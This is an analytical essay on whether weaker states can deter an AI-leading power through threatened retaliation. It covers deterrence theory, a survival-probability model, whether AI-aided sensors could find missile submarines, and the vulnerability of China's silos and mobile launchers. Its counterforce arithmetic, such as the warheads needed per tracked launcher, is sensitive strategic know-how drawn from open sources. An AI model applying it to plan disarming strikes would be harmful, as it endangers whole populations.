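# Deterrence by Punishment: Whether Weaker Actors Can Hold Back a Leader in AI by Threatening Retaliation

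## What a threat of retaliation needs in order to deter

Deterrence is the attempt to keep an adversary from doing something by convincing it that the act would not be worthwhile. A state can prepare to defeat an attack, so that the attacker expects to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Or it can threaten to hurt the attacker afterwards, even if it cannot stop the attack, which is deterrence by punishment. Weaker states have long relied on this kind of threat because hurting a strong opponent takes far less than beating one.

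A state whose AI is well ahead of its rivals' (an AI leader) might locate hidden weapons, shoot down more missiles and break into more military networks than any state can today. Its rivals might then be unable to defend themselves but still able to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states. He argued that while deterrence holds, a lead in AI brings large advantages but not complete domination. If AI undermines deterrence, the leader could coerce its adversaries as no state has before.

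### Punishment and denial

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 Princeton monograph, and developed a fuller theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He began by separating deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which works on its capabilities. Denial is close to defence, because an army that can hold its ground discourages an invader by making it expect to lose. Punishment leaves the invader's chances on the battlefield unchanged but threatens it with harm even if it wins. Schaub (2009) puts this in terms of expected value. The adversary compares what it can expect from complying with what it can expect from defying, and denial reduces the expected gains from defiance while punishment increases the expected losses.

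Threats of denial and threats of punishment each have a weakness, as Colonel Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, drawing on Snyder's monograph. A denial threat is easy to believe, but the damage it would cause is limited and the attacker can calculate it in advance. A punishment threat would cause much greater damage, which nobody can calculate well, but the defender is less likely to carry it out because the attacker may hit back just as hard. Snyder did not think the line between the two was perfectly sharp. For instance, a strike on the port from which an invasion sails both hurts the invader and obstructs the invasion.

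The difference between denial and punishment matters in practice for a state facing an AI leader. Denial requires the state to keep up with the leader through a whole campaign, while punishment requires it to get enough of a retaliatory attack past the leader's defenses only once.

### Four conditions

The means of retaliation must survive the attack and then reach something the attacker values. The attacker must know what would trigger retaliation and must believe that the victim will carry it out.

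Early optimists about nuclear weapons often overlooked the first two conditions. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter (1959), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. He put the chance that any one of the bombers would survive the attack at about one in a million, even if all ten stood at separate points under very strong shelters. The few already airborne would have to fly through alert air defences. A state deters with what it would have left after being struck first, which is why strategists speak of a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

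Wohlstetter broke the ability to retaliate into six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to run safely and affordably in peacetime. It has to survive an attack, and its commanders have to be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. Its weapons then need enough fuel to reach enemy territory, and they have to penetrate the defences there and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. He also warned that the attacker can watch how the defender performs at every hurdle and choose its moment, so a defender should not assume the attacker shares its uncertainty. This warning applies with some force to a rival with excellent intelligence.

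The weaker side may have the advantage on the third condition, will. Winter-Levy, following Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, argues that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk of escalation. He points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington's leverage over Moscow does not extend to the issues Russia cares about most. Territorial integrity and the survival of the regime are the usual examples. Threats to retaliate over smaller provocations are less credible, since few people believe that a state would risk its own destruction over them.

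The fourth condition, which governments most often meet only in part, is that the target must understand what the threat is meant to achieve. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target has to know what the other side wants and see that its own behaviour determines whether it suffers. The threat must therefore include an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies, because an attacker that expects to suffer either way has no reason to hold back. France makes the core of what it forbids clear enough, but deliberately keeps the exact limits of its "vital interests" vague. Fried explains in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* that an adversary who knew precisely where those limits were could operate safely just below them. France also reserves the option of a single nuclear warning shot to warn an adversary who has misjudged them.

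### Why parity is not needed

France also supplied the best-known argument that a small force can be enough. The U.S. Naval Institute's *French Navy New Raison d'être* (1975) traces it to 1952, when a few officers in a "Special Weapons" bureau reasoned that a limited number of atomic bombs would do because a country like France was only a "limited stake" in world politics. General Pierre Gallois developed this into a theory of how the weak can deter the strong, and Charles de Gaulle declared in 1963 that deterrence is proportional to the stake. Hyland's *French Nuclear Forces* (1985) summarizes this doctrine of proportional deterrence as the claim that a weak state can deter a strong one when the damage it can inflict outweighs the value of conquering it.

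In this literature, unacceptable damage is harm that an attacker judges to outweigh its gain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle’s Force de Dissuasion* (1964) supposed that the Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry in order to annihilate the United States. It would hardly accept the same losses for France. Gallois wrote that if the Hungarian government of November 1956 had been able to inflict just three "Hiroshimas" on the Soviet Union, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of occupying the country. Nobody can test that conjecture, but it shows how little damage a weaker state needs to threaten under the doctrine. This low requirement also explains why France aimed at cities. Destroying Soviet missile sites would have taken far more weapons and far better intelligence, while Moscow and Leningrad were large, fixed targets. President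 Emmanuel Macron followed the same reasoning in 2020 when, according to *French nuclear weapons 2023* (2023), he promised an aggressor "absolutely unacceptable damages" to its political, economic and military centres.

Proportional deterrence is an argument about value, and it largely assumes that the weapons can be delivered. Wohlstetter criticised Gallois for this, writing that his "simple arithmetic" rested on unstated and extremely optimistic assumptions about how well dispersed missile sites would withstand an attack from fairly close range. An arsenal can also stop being sufficient. French doctrine has always allowed the force to change with an adversary's defences, and on 2 March 2026 Macron announced the first increase in the French warhead stockpile since 1992 and an end to disclosing its size. Fried reads the increase as a possible quiet erosion of the principle of strict sufficiency.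 She also notes that the speech did not include the words "unacceptable damage"; Macron said instead that a state France struck would "not recover".

### A simple model

Gallois asked how much damage would outweigh the prize, and Wohlstetter asked whether any weapon would arrive. A short formula can hold both questions. It is the author's own simplification, useful for seeing which quantities matter and no use for forecasting a war. A threat of retaliation deters an attack if

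P × D > G

where D is the damage that retaliation would do, G is the attacker's gain, and P is the chance that at least one weapon arrives. All three are the attacker's estimates, since the attacker makes the decision. The chance P has several parts:

P = w(1 − c)[1 − (1 − s·t)^N]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | chance that the victim's leaders order retaliation |
| c | chance of a common-cause failure: one event, such as a shared software flaw, that disables the whole force |
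| s | chance that a given weapon survives the attack |
| t | chance that a surviving weapon penetrates the defences |
| N | number of weapons before the attack |

Each weapon arrives with probability s·t, so it fails to arrive with probability 1 − s·t. All N weapons fail with probability (1 − s·t)^N. The bracket, 1 − (1 − s·t)^N, is therefore the probability that at least one gets through.

An attacker facing 20 weapons might expect to destroy nine in ten (s = 0.1) and intercept half of the rest (t = 0.5). Each weapon then has a 5 per cent chance of arriving. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 64 per cent. Including w and c lowers this. If the attacker thinks retaliation 80 per cent likely and puts the risk of a common-cause failure at 10 per cent, P falls to about 46 per cent, and the damage has to be worth a little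 over twice the gain. One nuclear weapon on a large city would easily meet that test if the prize were limited. Rovere's ten bombers would fail it badly, because with Wohlstetter's one-in-a-million odds of survival, and no air defences at all, the chance that even one arrives is about one in 100,000.

Yamashita reproduces an earlier, similar inequality by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. Here p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the attacker's costs and damage, and B is its benefit. George counts the benefit only if retaliation does not come. In the model above, the attacker keeps its gain either way, because a state that relies on punishment cannot take the gain away, so the condition for deterrence is harder to meet. If the probability of retaliation is 46 per cent, George's inequality requires combined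 costs and damage of about 1.2 times the benefit.

More weapons can make up for some losses but not others. If better sensors halve s to 0.05, the 64 per cent drops to 40 per cent, and doubling the force to 40 weapons restores it. More weapons of the same kind do not reduce c. If the attacker believes it has an even chance of disabling the entire force at once, P cannot exceed one half, whether the victim owns 20 weapons or 2,000.

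The model's weakest assumption is that, apart from c, each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. If all 20 warheads are on a single submarine with a 10 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that any arrive is about 10 per cent, not 64, because losing the submarine means losing every warhead. The model also ignores any weapons that arrive after the first, so it understates the threat from a large nuclear force.

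### How AI could undo a second strike

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security whom 80,000 Hours interviewed with Winter-Levy, named three ways to undermine a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". To do this, it would need to know the position of every submarine and mobile launcher. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders to the rival's forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

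In the model, finding the weapons lowers s and intercepting them lowers t. Cutting the command network raises c, because even intact weapons go unused if no order reaches them. An AI leader does not have to perfect any of the three. Halving both s and t in the example lowers the chance that one weapon arrives from 64 per cent to about 22 per cent.

The side that hides can use the same technology, though. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, advanced AI will speed up the old contest between hiders and finders without ending it. Hiders could splice false images into satellite feeds, or send out underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. A decisive lead may therefore be brief, and hard for the leader to recognise while it lasts. An attacker that doubts its estimate of s has good reason to assume a higher value.

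How much is at stake on these three routes depends on what kind of superiority AI brings. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself, through an ocean transparent enough to expose submarines, the tracking of all mobile launchers, or a missile defence that removes the rival's ability to strike back. (Their own remedy is for states to threaten sabotage of any AI project that aims at such dominance.)

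Gallois could also treat the prize, G, as small because it was only France. If disarming one rival were a step towards a strategic monopoly, with lasting control over all rivals, G would be far larger, and a force sized to protect a limited stake might no longer be enough to deter an attack.

Under subnuclear dominance, a nuclear-armed state keeps its last resort, but a state without nuclear weapons has no such protection and must punish by other means. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, counts sanctions and retaliatory airstrikes as punishment, and Yamashita allows that newer non-nuclear weapons may also serve the purpose, though they serve it less well than nuclear weapons do. Tertrais (2018) writes in *Tailored Deterrence* that conventional weapons could conceivably destroy a state as a functioning whole, but only through repeated raids and with less assurance of success.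 Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls conventional threats "contestable" because the results of conventional battle are so hard to predict that the target may doubt whether the threatener can carry them out.

Twenty conventional missiles with the odds of the earlier example would land one warhead on average, and a great power can withstand the damage from one conventional warhead. A conventional force therefore needs enough missiles or drones for the damage to add up after losses. A weaker actor could instead withhold something that the leader cannot quickly replace, such as a mineral or a machine. This threat doesn't require any weapon to survive or get through defenses, but the leader can escape it by finding another supplier before the shortage hurts.

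## Missile submarines: whether AI could find them

A missile submarine is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles and hides underwater on patrol. Governments buy them because s, the chance that a weapon survives an attack, is higher for a submarine at sea than for any weapon on land. A silo cannot move and a truck needs solid ground, but American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). Seawater also absorbs light and most radio waves, so a satellite that can photograph a truck can detect very little of a submerged boat. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks American boats at sea are essentially invulnerable now and expects them to remain so for at least twenty years.

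A boat in port has no such protection. Stefanick assumes that satellites can see it, and drones may be able to reach it. According to Marine Technology News' *New Year, New Gear* (2026), Ukraine's security service claimed in December 2025 that an underwater drone had struck a conventional Russian submarine inside Novorossiysk harbour. For a submarine force, N is therefore the number of boats on patrol, not the number of warheads they carry.

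Britain and France do badly on this measure. Each has four missile submarines and a policy of always keeping at least one at sea. Neither publishes how many are out on a given day, but in ordinary peacetime N is close to 1. If every boat has an even chance of escaping, a country with one boat at sea has a 50 per cent chance of being able to retaliate, while a country with five has a 97 per cent chance. One surviving boat could destroy several large cities, which easily meets Gallois's test for deterring an invasion, but few would believe a threat to do so in response to a trade embargo or a cyberattack.

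The "transparent oceans" debate is about whether new sensors will expose these boats. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that countering detection may become impossible. David Stupples, an electronic-warfare specialist cited by Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The most detailed recent studies disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) describes the seas as "far from transparent", at least for now. Pimpale (2026), in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts much of this as a description of today's sensors, but argues that a state with a large lead in AI could build enough of them to expose a rival's fleet within two to four years.

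### The arithmetic of a search

A hunter's sensor covers only a small patch of sea at a time, and the target moves. A boat can slip into water that the hunter has already searched, so the chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without reaching 100 per cent. The standard formula for a random search is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−n·w·v·t/A)

where n is the number of hunters, w the width of the strip that each one sweeps, v their speed, t the time spent searching and A the area.

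Stefanick models ten American attack submarines searching for five Chinese or five Russian missile submarines. Each missile submarine patrols its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, and two attack submarines search each region at 10 kilometres per hour. The assumptions favour the searchers, who know the boundaries of every region, detect everything within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. They still need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular missile submarine. The chance of finding all five is 77 per cent in that time and about 10 per cent after 60 days. Searching for both countries' submarines at once would take twenty of the United States' roughly fifty attack submarines.

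The same formula shows what a small fleet loses and how it can make up for the loss. If all ten hunters looked for a single boat in a single region of that size, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in about 37 days. In 10 million square kilometres of open ocean they would need about 625 days, far longer than a patrol lasts. A country with one boat at sea therefore depends heavily on A. (Stefanick studies only the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, so applying his numbers to Britain and France is an inference.)

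A detected submarine's position is useful only briefly, because the submarine keeps moving. Pimpale puts the lethal radius of a one-megaton nuclear depth charge at 2.25 miles, or about 3.6 kilometres. An hour after its last detection, a submarine moving at 5 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 80 square kilometres, which two such weapons would roughly cover. After a day, the circle would be 45,000 square kilometres and the attacker would need more than a thousand weapons. A disarming strike requires a recent position for every submarine at the same moment.

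### What each sensor can do

The ranges below come from Stefanick, except for the low-frequency sonar and the depth limit of the laser, which are Pimpale's figures.

| Method | Range | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km against a slow submarine | Quieter machinery, low speed, decoys that play recordings |
| Passive sonar on a long seabed array | 5–63 km against a slow submarine | The same, plus jamming and attacks on cables |
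| Active sonar | 3.5–5 km at high frequency in the Yellow Sea; perhaps 50–100 km at low frequency | Sound-absorbing coatings; hearing the pulse early and moving away |
| Magnetic sensing | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Decoys, less magnetic hulls |
| Radar images of wakes from orbit | No reliable detection of slow, deep boats | Going slow and deep, jamming |
| Laser from orbit | Boats within about 200 m of the surface, under clear sky | Diving deeper, cloud, decoys |
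| Trailing drones | About 10 km between drones that pass on the trail | Seabed sensors, escorts, decoys |

**Passive sonar** listens for the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It is the main detection method because sound travels well in water and listening does not reveal the listener's position. Ocean noise limits what it can detect, and in the deep South China Sea that noise can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. Modern submarines are also so quiet that two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Ocean warming may make listening even harder. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that acoustic detection range is shrinking in most of the areas it examines.

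Machine learning can help pick a faint submarine out of this noise. Making a detector more sensitive produces more false alarms, and a better classifier eases that trade-off. Stefanick reports that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing, and that their published performance still falls off when the signal is weak relative to the background noise. The networks also need recordings of the boats they are meant to recognise. Sanchez, who examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics as well as AI, concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Pimpale agrees that better sonar processing alone would not remove the submarine's advantage. In Stefanick's search, extending the detection range from 10 to 15 kilometres would cut the 180 days to 120. Peck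 (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that the Navy tried out AI-powered sonar during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise. An exercise cannot show how well the sonar would work against a missile submarine that is trying to stay away from it.

**Active sonar** sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. With a range of 100 kilometres, a low-frequency system would sweep a strip ten times as wide as Stefanick's attack submarines do. But the echo has to travel back to the sonar, so the submarine usually hears the pulse long before the operator can detect the submarine. The submarine can then turn away, which a random-search formula doesn't allow for.

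**Magnetic sensors** measure the distortion that a large steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field. The distortion fades with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine at 6 kilometres instead of 1 requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Data processing cannot change that rate, and a more sensitive sensor is easier to fool with a decoy. An aircraft can use a magnetic sensor to confirm a contact but not to search an ocean.

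**Radar satellites** look for the faint pattern that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. They use synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a sharp image and works at night and through cloud. American and Soviet scientists began studying the technique in the 1970s. Stefanick cites a Chinese simulation in which the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was high, or when the radar was far away relative to its speed, as it is in orbit. Missile submarines on patrol deliberately stay slow and deep. Pimpale concedes that wakes show best near the surface, which makes radar a bigger danger to Chinese and Russian submarines in shallow seas than to American ones.

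**Lasers** of some wavelengths can penetrate seawater. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres per second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times as it passes. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts. Anything else of that size in the water would cause a false contact. If the beam's tracks lay 100 metres apart, one such laser would take about 165 days to cover 10 million square kilometres once. To cover that area every hour, an attacker would need roughly 4,000 beams over it at any moment, and many times as many in orbit, because each satellite spends most of its time elsewhere.

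Pimpale notes that an attacker hindered by cloud can wait for a clear day. That works better against one boat than against several. Stefanick's figures put average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait at between 50 and 80 per cent. If the sky over each of five widely separated boats were clear half the time, all five would be under clear sky at once only about 3 per cent of the time. Again, a country with a single boat at sea is worse off, unless the boat stays too deep for the laser to reach.

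**Underwater drones** are the most serious part of Pimpale's case, because a state that mass-produces them can raise n, the number of searchers. Suppose 1,000 drones could each hear a submarine 1 kilometre away while cruising at 9.3 kilometres per hour. The search formula gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding a submarine in a 600,000-square-kilometre region in about four days, but in 10 million square kilometres they would need more than two months. A Chinese study that Stefanick cites gives a large drone with an advanced fuel cell a range of 2,780 kilometres at that speed, which is less than two weeks of travel.

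Drones would find it harder to keep trailing a submarine than to start. A drone that runs low on energy has to hand over to another one nearby, and nobody knows in advance where the submarine will be by then. Stefanick estimates that, if drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, a relay across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them on station, with more in transit or under repair. The submarine might well hear a signal that carries that far. Pimpale proposes small reactors to solve the energy problem. Stefanick replies that a drone with a reactor would need all the quieting of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much. Progress has been slow. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* that Boeing's very large Orca drone is about five years late.

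Pimpale proposes combining these methods and doesn't claim that any would be decisive alone. He doesn't need to find every boat, since in his wider scenario missile defences deal with the rest. Combining independent sensors weeds out false alarms, but a submarine that goes deep and slow evades both radar and lasers, so the two fail together. More computing power may not help either. Stefanick points to theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system loses its targets even with unlimited computing. An AI leader would need better data from the sea, which means putting a great deal of hardware in orbit and in the water. Pimpale's one exception is a compact detector for the neutrinos that every reactor emits, which no hull can block. He calls it a wildcard and admits that nobody knows whether the physics allows it.

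### Protected waters and China's sensor network

Cote (2019) argues that undersea geography partly determines the contest between submarines and their hunters. The United States sends its submarines straight into deep ocean. Russia and China would have to send theirs past the territory of American allies to get there, so they keep them close to home in defended waters called bastions. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's are probably in the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea.

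A bastion is smaller than an ocean, which makes missile submarines easier to find, but the defender can also hunt the intruder there. The longer a foreign attack submarine searches, the more likely it is to run into a seabed sensor, a minefield or a patrol aircraft. Stefanick models this as two simultaneous random searches. If the defender's sensors detect the intruder at three times the rate at which the intruder detects missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection three times out of four. An intruder already trailing a missile submarine is also at risk, because the submarine can lead it over friendly sensors, a tactic known as delousing. The defender can use active sonar freely, since it doesn't need to hide, and its drones are close to their bases. Russia's Surrogat drone, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail.

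AI can be used in this defence at least as easily as in the attack. Fixed sensors in home waters collect years of data for training a classifier, and generative models can produce more convincing decoy noises. Stefanick expects generated noises to be a modest improvement, since a loop of recorded submarine noise already works fairly well.

China has invested heavily in such a network. It completed a shore-based fibre-optic listening array in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced a five-year plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on surveillance of the South and East China seas. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer system for tracking submarines continuously across several seas and oceans. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, claim that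 such a system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would require many layers of linked active and passive sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on each target's sound.

If the 5 per cent figure applied to missile submarines on patrol, a country with one boat at sea would have almost no chance of retaliating, while one with ten would still have a 40 per cent chance. However, Western missile submarines do not need to enter the waters where China's sensors are most densely placed. The boats most at risk there are American attack submarines, so for now the sensor network does more to protect China's own deterrent than to threaten other countries' deterrents.

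Britain and France have no comparable sanctuary, so their missile submarines rely on the open Atlantic. The submarines are most vulnerable near their bases, where an intruder could detect one as it leaves instead of having to search the ocean for it. In December 2025, Britain launched a programme called Atlantic Bastion to link drones, ships, aircraft and sensors into AI-enabled networks across the North Atlantic. Its stated purposes include guarding cables and pipelines, but a network that can detect Russian submarines could also help Britain keep them away from its own submarines' routes.

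### The Cold War window

Submarines have lost their ability to hide before. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines carrying them had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale describes how the US Navy laid microphones on the seabed there. The microphones picked up sound that a layer of the deep ocean carries for hundreds of miles, and gave aircraft and attack submarines a rough position to search from. Longer-range missiles later let the Soviet boats stay in their bastions, but the Americans followed them there by towing microphones, tapping undersea communication lines and using much quieter submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

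This is good evidence that a window of vulnerability can open and last for years, but weaker evidence that AI will open the next one. The American advantage came mainly from the noise of Soviet submarines, and shrank as the Soviet Union built quieter ones. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were already too quiet for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun.

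Pimpale's remaining argument is about speed. He estimates that even with extremely advanced AI, a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years to enter service, while satellites might take only one or two. A state that fell behind in quieting could therefore be exposed for several years. But it could change patrol areas, dive deeper, lay decoys and jam the new sensors much sooner than it could field a new submarine. It would probably also get some warning, because active radars and lasers can be detected when they transmit. Pimpale suggests hiding a radar function inside a commercial constellation such as Starlink, but something would still have to transmit the powerful pulses.

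The Soviet Union could tolerate a period when its submarines were vulnerable because it also had well over a thousand missile silos. France could fall back on nuclear-armed aircraft, though an attacker can find their bases easily. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines. Its fastest remedy would be to send a second boat to sea. If each boat had an even chance of surviving, this would raise the chance of retaliation from 50 to 75 per cent. Britain could not keep two boats at sea for long, because it has only four and needs time for refits and crew training.

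## China's land-based missiles: silos, mobile launchers and satellite tracking

Unlike Britain and France, China keeps most of its nuclear weapons on land. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), estimates that China has about 620 warheads, including about 509 for land-based missiles and 72 for its six missile submarines. Some of the land-based missiles sit in silos, hardened underground shafts that satellites can easily locate and that more accurate weapons threaten. Others travel on mobile launchers, trucks that survive by moving and hiding, which better tracking would make harder. China has the money and the industry to respond to both threats.

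### The force and its growth

The figures below come from a survey published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and cover intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most of which can reach the continental United States.

| Basing | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Silos in three new fields (DF-31B missiles) | 320 | 150 |
| Other silos (DF-5 missiles) | 23 | 71 |
| Mobile launchers (DF-31A, DF-31AG and DF-41 missiles) | 132 | 188 |

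China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, whose range of 4,000 kilometres covers Guam but not the American mainland. Perhaps a third of them have a nuclear mission.

In 2020 China began building new silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced about 3 kilometres apart. The number of silos that contain missiles is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Some silos may not have worked at first. According to American intelligence reports from early 2024, corruption had resulted in lids that would have hindered a launch.

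In 2019 China had about 290 warheads. The U.S. Department of Defense expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although it reports that production slowed in 2024. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China added only about 20 in 2025. To reach 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add 76 to 95 a year. It would still have far fewer than the United States (about 3,700) or Russia (about 4,400).

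### A deterrent that rested on doubt

For decades China relied on a nuclear force that might well not have survived a determined attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled a simplified nuclear exchange in which an enemy strikes first and China retaliates with what remains. With the Soviet Union as the attacker in 1984 and the United States as the attacker in 2000 and 2010, he found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured. He concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence.

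Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls the principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the attacker must not be confident of destroying everything. In the earlier formula, any chance of retaliation above 10 per cent deters if the damage would be ten times the gain. Mao Zedong seems to have reasoned similarly. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. But Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and an attacker with better sensors may be much less uncertain.

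Chinese leaders decided that their force no longer met their own standard. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, explains that they had built it against the Soviet Union and it could do little to the United States. After 2011 they came to see Washington as their main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. They worried most that American missile defences and counterforce weapons (those aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces) would leave China unable to strike back. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) had warned that American capabilities might push China to expand its arsenal or adopt launch on warning (firing before incoming missiles land).

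Bracken (2020) suggests in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that AI-directed search may explain a forecast doubling of China's strategic forces. It is unlikely to have been the original motive, because by Zhang's dates Beijing had settled the scale of the build-up several years before AI became as capable as it is now. Better tracking could still affect how far the build-up goes, which Zhang expects to depend heavily on the defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds.

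### What accuracy did to silos

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) combine geospatial analysis with unclassified models of attacks on nuclear forces. They argue that technology is undermining the first two methods and that post-Cold War reductions have weakened the third. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary for the Belfer Center, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, because submarine navigation and missile guidance had improved.

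One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have destroyed about 18 of them in 1985 and about 180 in 2017. A second warhead at each silo in 2017 would have left two intact on average, assuming that one miss does not make another more likely. Modern AI contributed little to this change. An attacker does not have to search for silos, so most of an AI leader's advantage against them would come from these earlier improvements rather than from AI.

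China has nevertheless built hundreds of silos, and the difficulty of destroying them all helps to explain why. Aiming two warheads at each of its 343 silos would take 686 warheads. Even then, if 100 silos held missiles, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one missile survived. Empty silos also help China, because an attacker that cannot tell which ones are loaded has to strike them all. In 2024 Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs, which shows how easily China can hide activity there. The silo fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so the United States would probably have to use nuclear weapons against them.

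Missiles that survive an attack would still have to reach their targets. One or two might not deter an attacker with good missile defences, and space-based interceptors might hit missiles as they rise from the silo fields.

### Hunting a mobile launcher

In peacetime the attacker may not have to track China's mobile launchers, because, as Pimpale points out, China keeps them in garrisons, where they are fixed targets. Tracking becomes necessary once China has raised its alert level and sent them out.

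A satellite images the truck, an analyst or a computer recognises it, commanders order a strike, and a missile flies to the target. The truck can keep driving throughout, so the area the attacker has to hit grows with the square of the delay, as it does for a submarine. For a speed v and a delay T, that area is π(vT)².

Radar satellites are the natural choice for tracking mobile launchers because they can image the ground through cloud. But a satellite in low orbit passes over any one place quickly, and the gap before the next pass is called the revisit time. An attacker that wants to strike every launcher simultaneously cannot wait for a fresh image of each one, so its latest images will on average be half a revisit time old.

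Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres per hour. Commanders need 5 minutes to issue the order, and the missile flies for 10 minutes, slightly longer than Pimpale assumes for a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. One warhead wrecks any truck within 3 kilometres. The table compares a human analyst who needs 20 minutes with an AI system that needs one minute. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that one commercial constellation of 21 camera satellites provides six looks a day, and that its owner plans 30. Six looks a day correspond to the table's four-hour gaps, and 30 to its 48-minute gaps. The speeds, decision times and blast radius are illustrative.

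| Time between looks | Analysis | Total delay | Distance driven | Area to strike | Warheads per truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 min | 155 min | 103 km | 33,500 km² | about 1,190 |
| 4 hours | 1 min | 136 min | 91 km | 25,800 km² | about 910 |
| 48 min | 20 min | 59 min | 39 km | 4,900 km² | about 170 |
| 48 min | 1 min | 40 min | 27 km | 2,200 km² | about 80 |
| Continuous | 20 min | 35 min | 23 km | 1,700 km² | about 60 |
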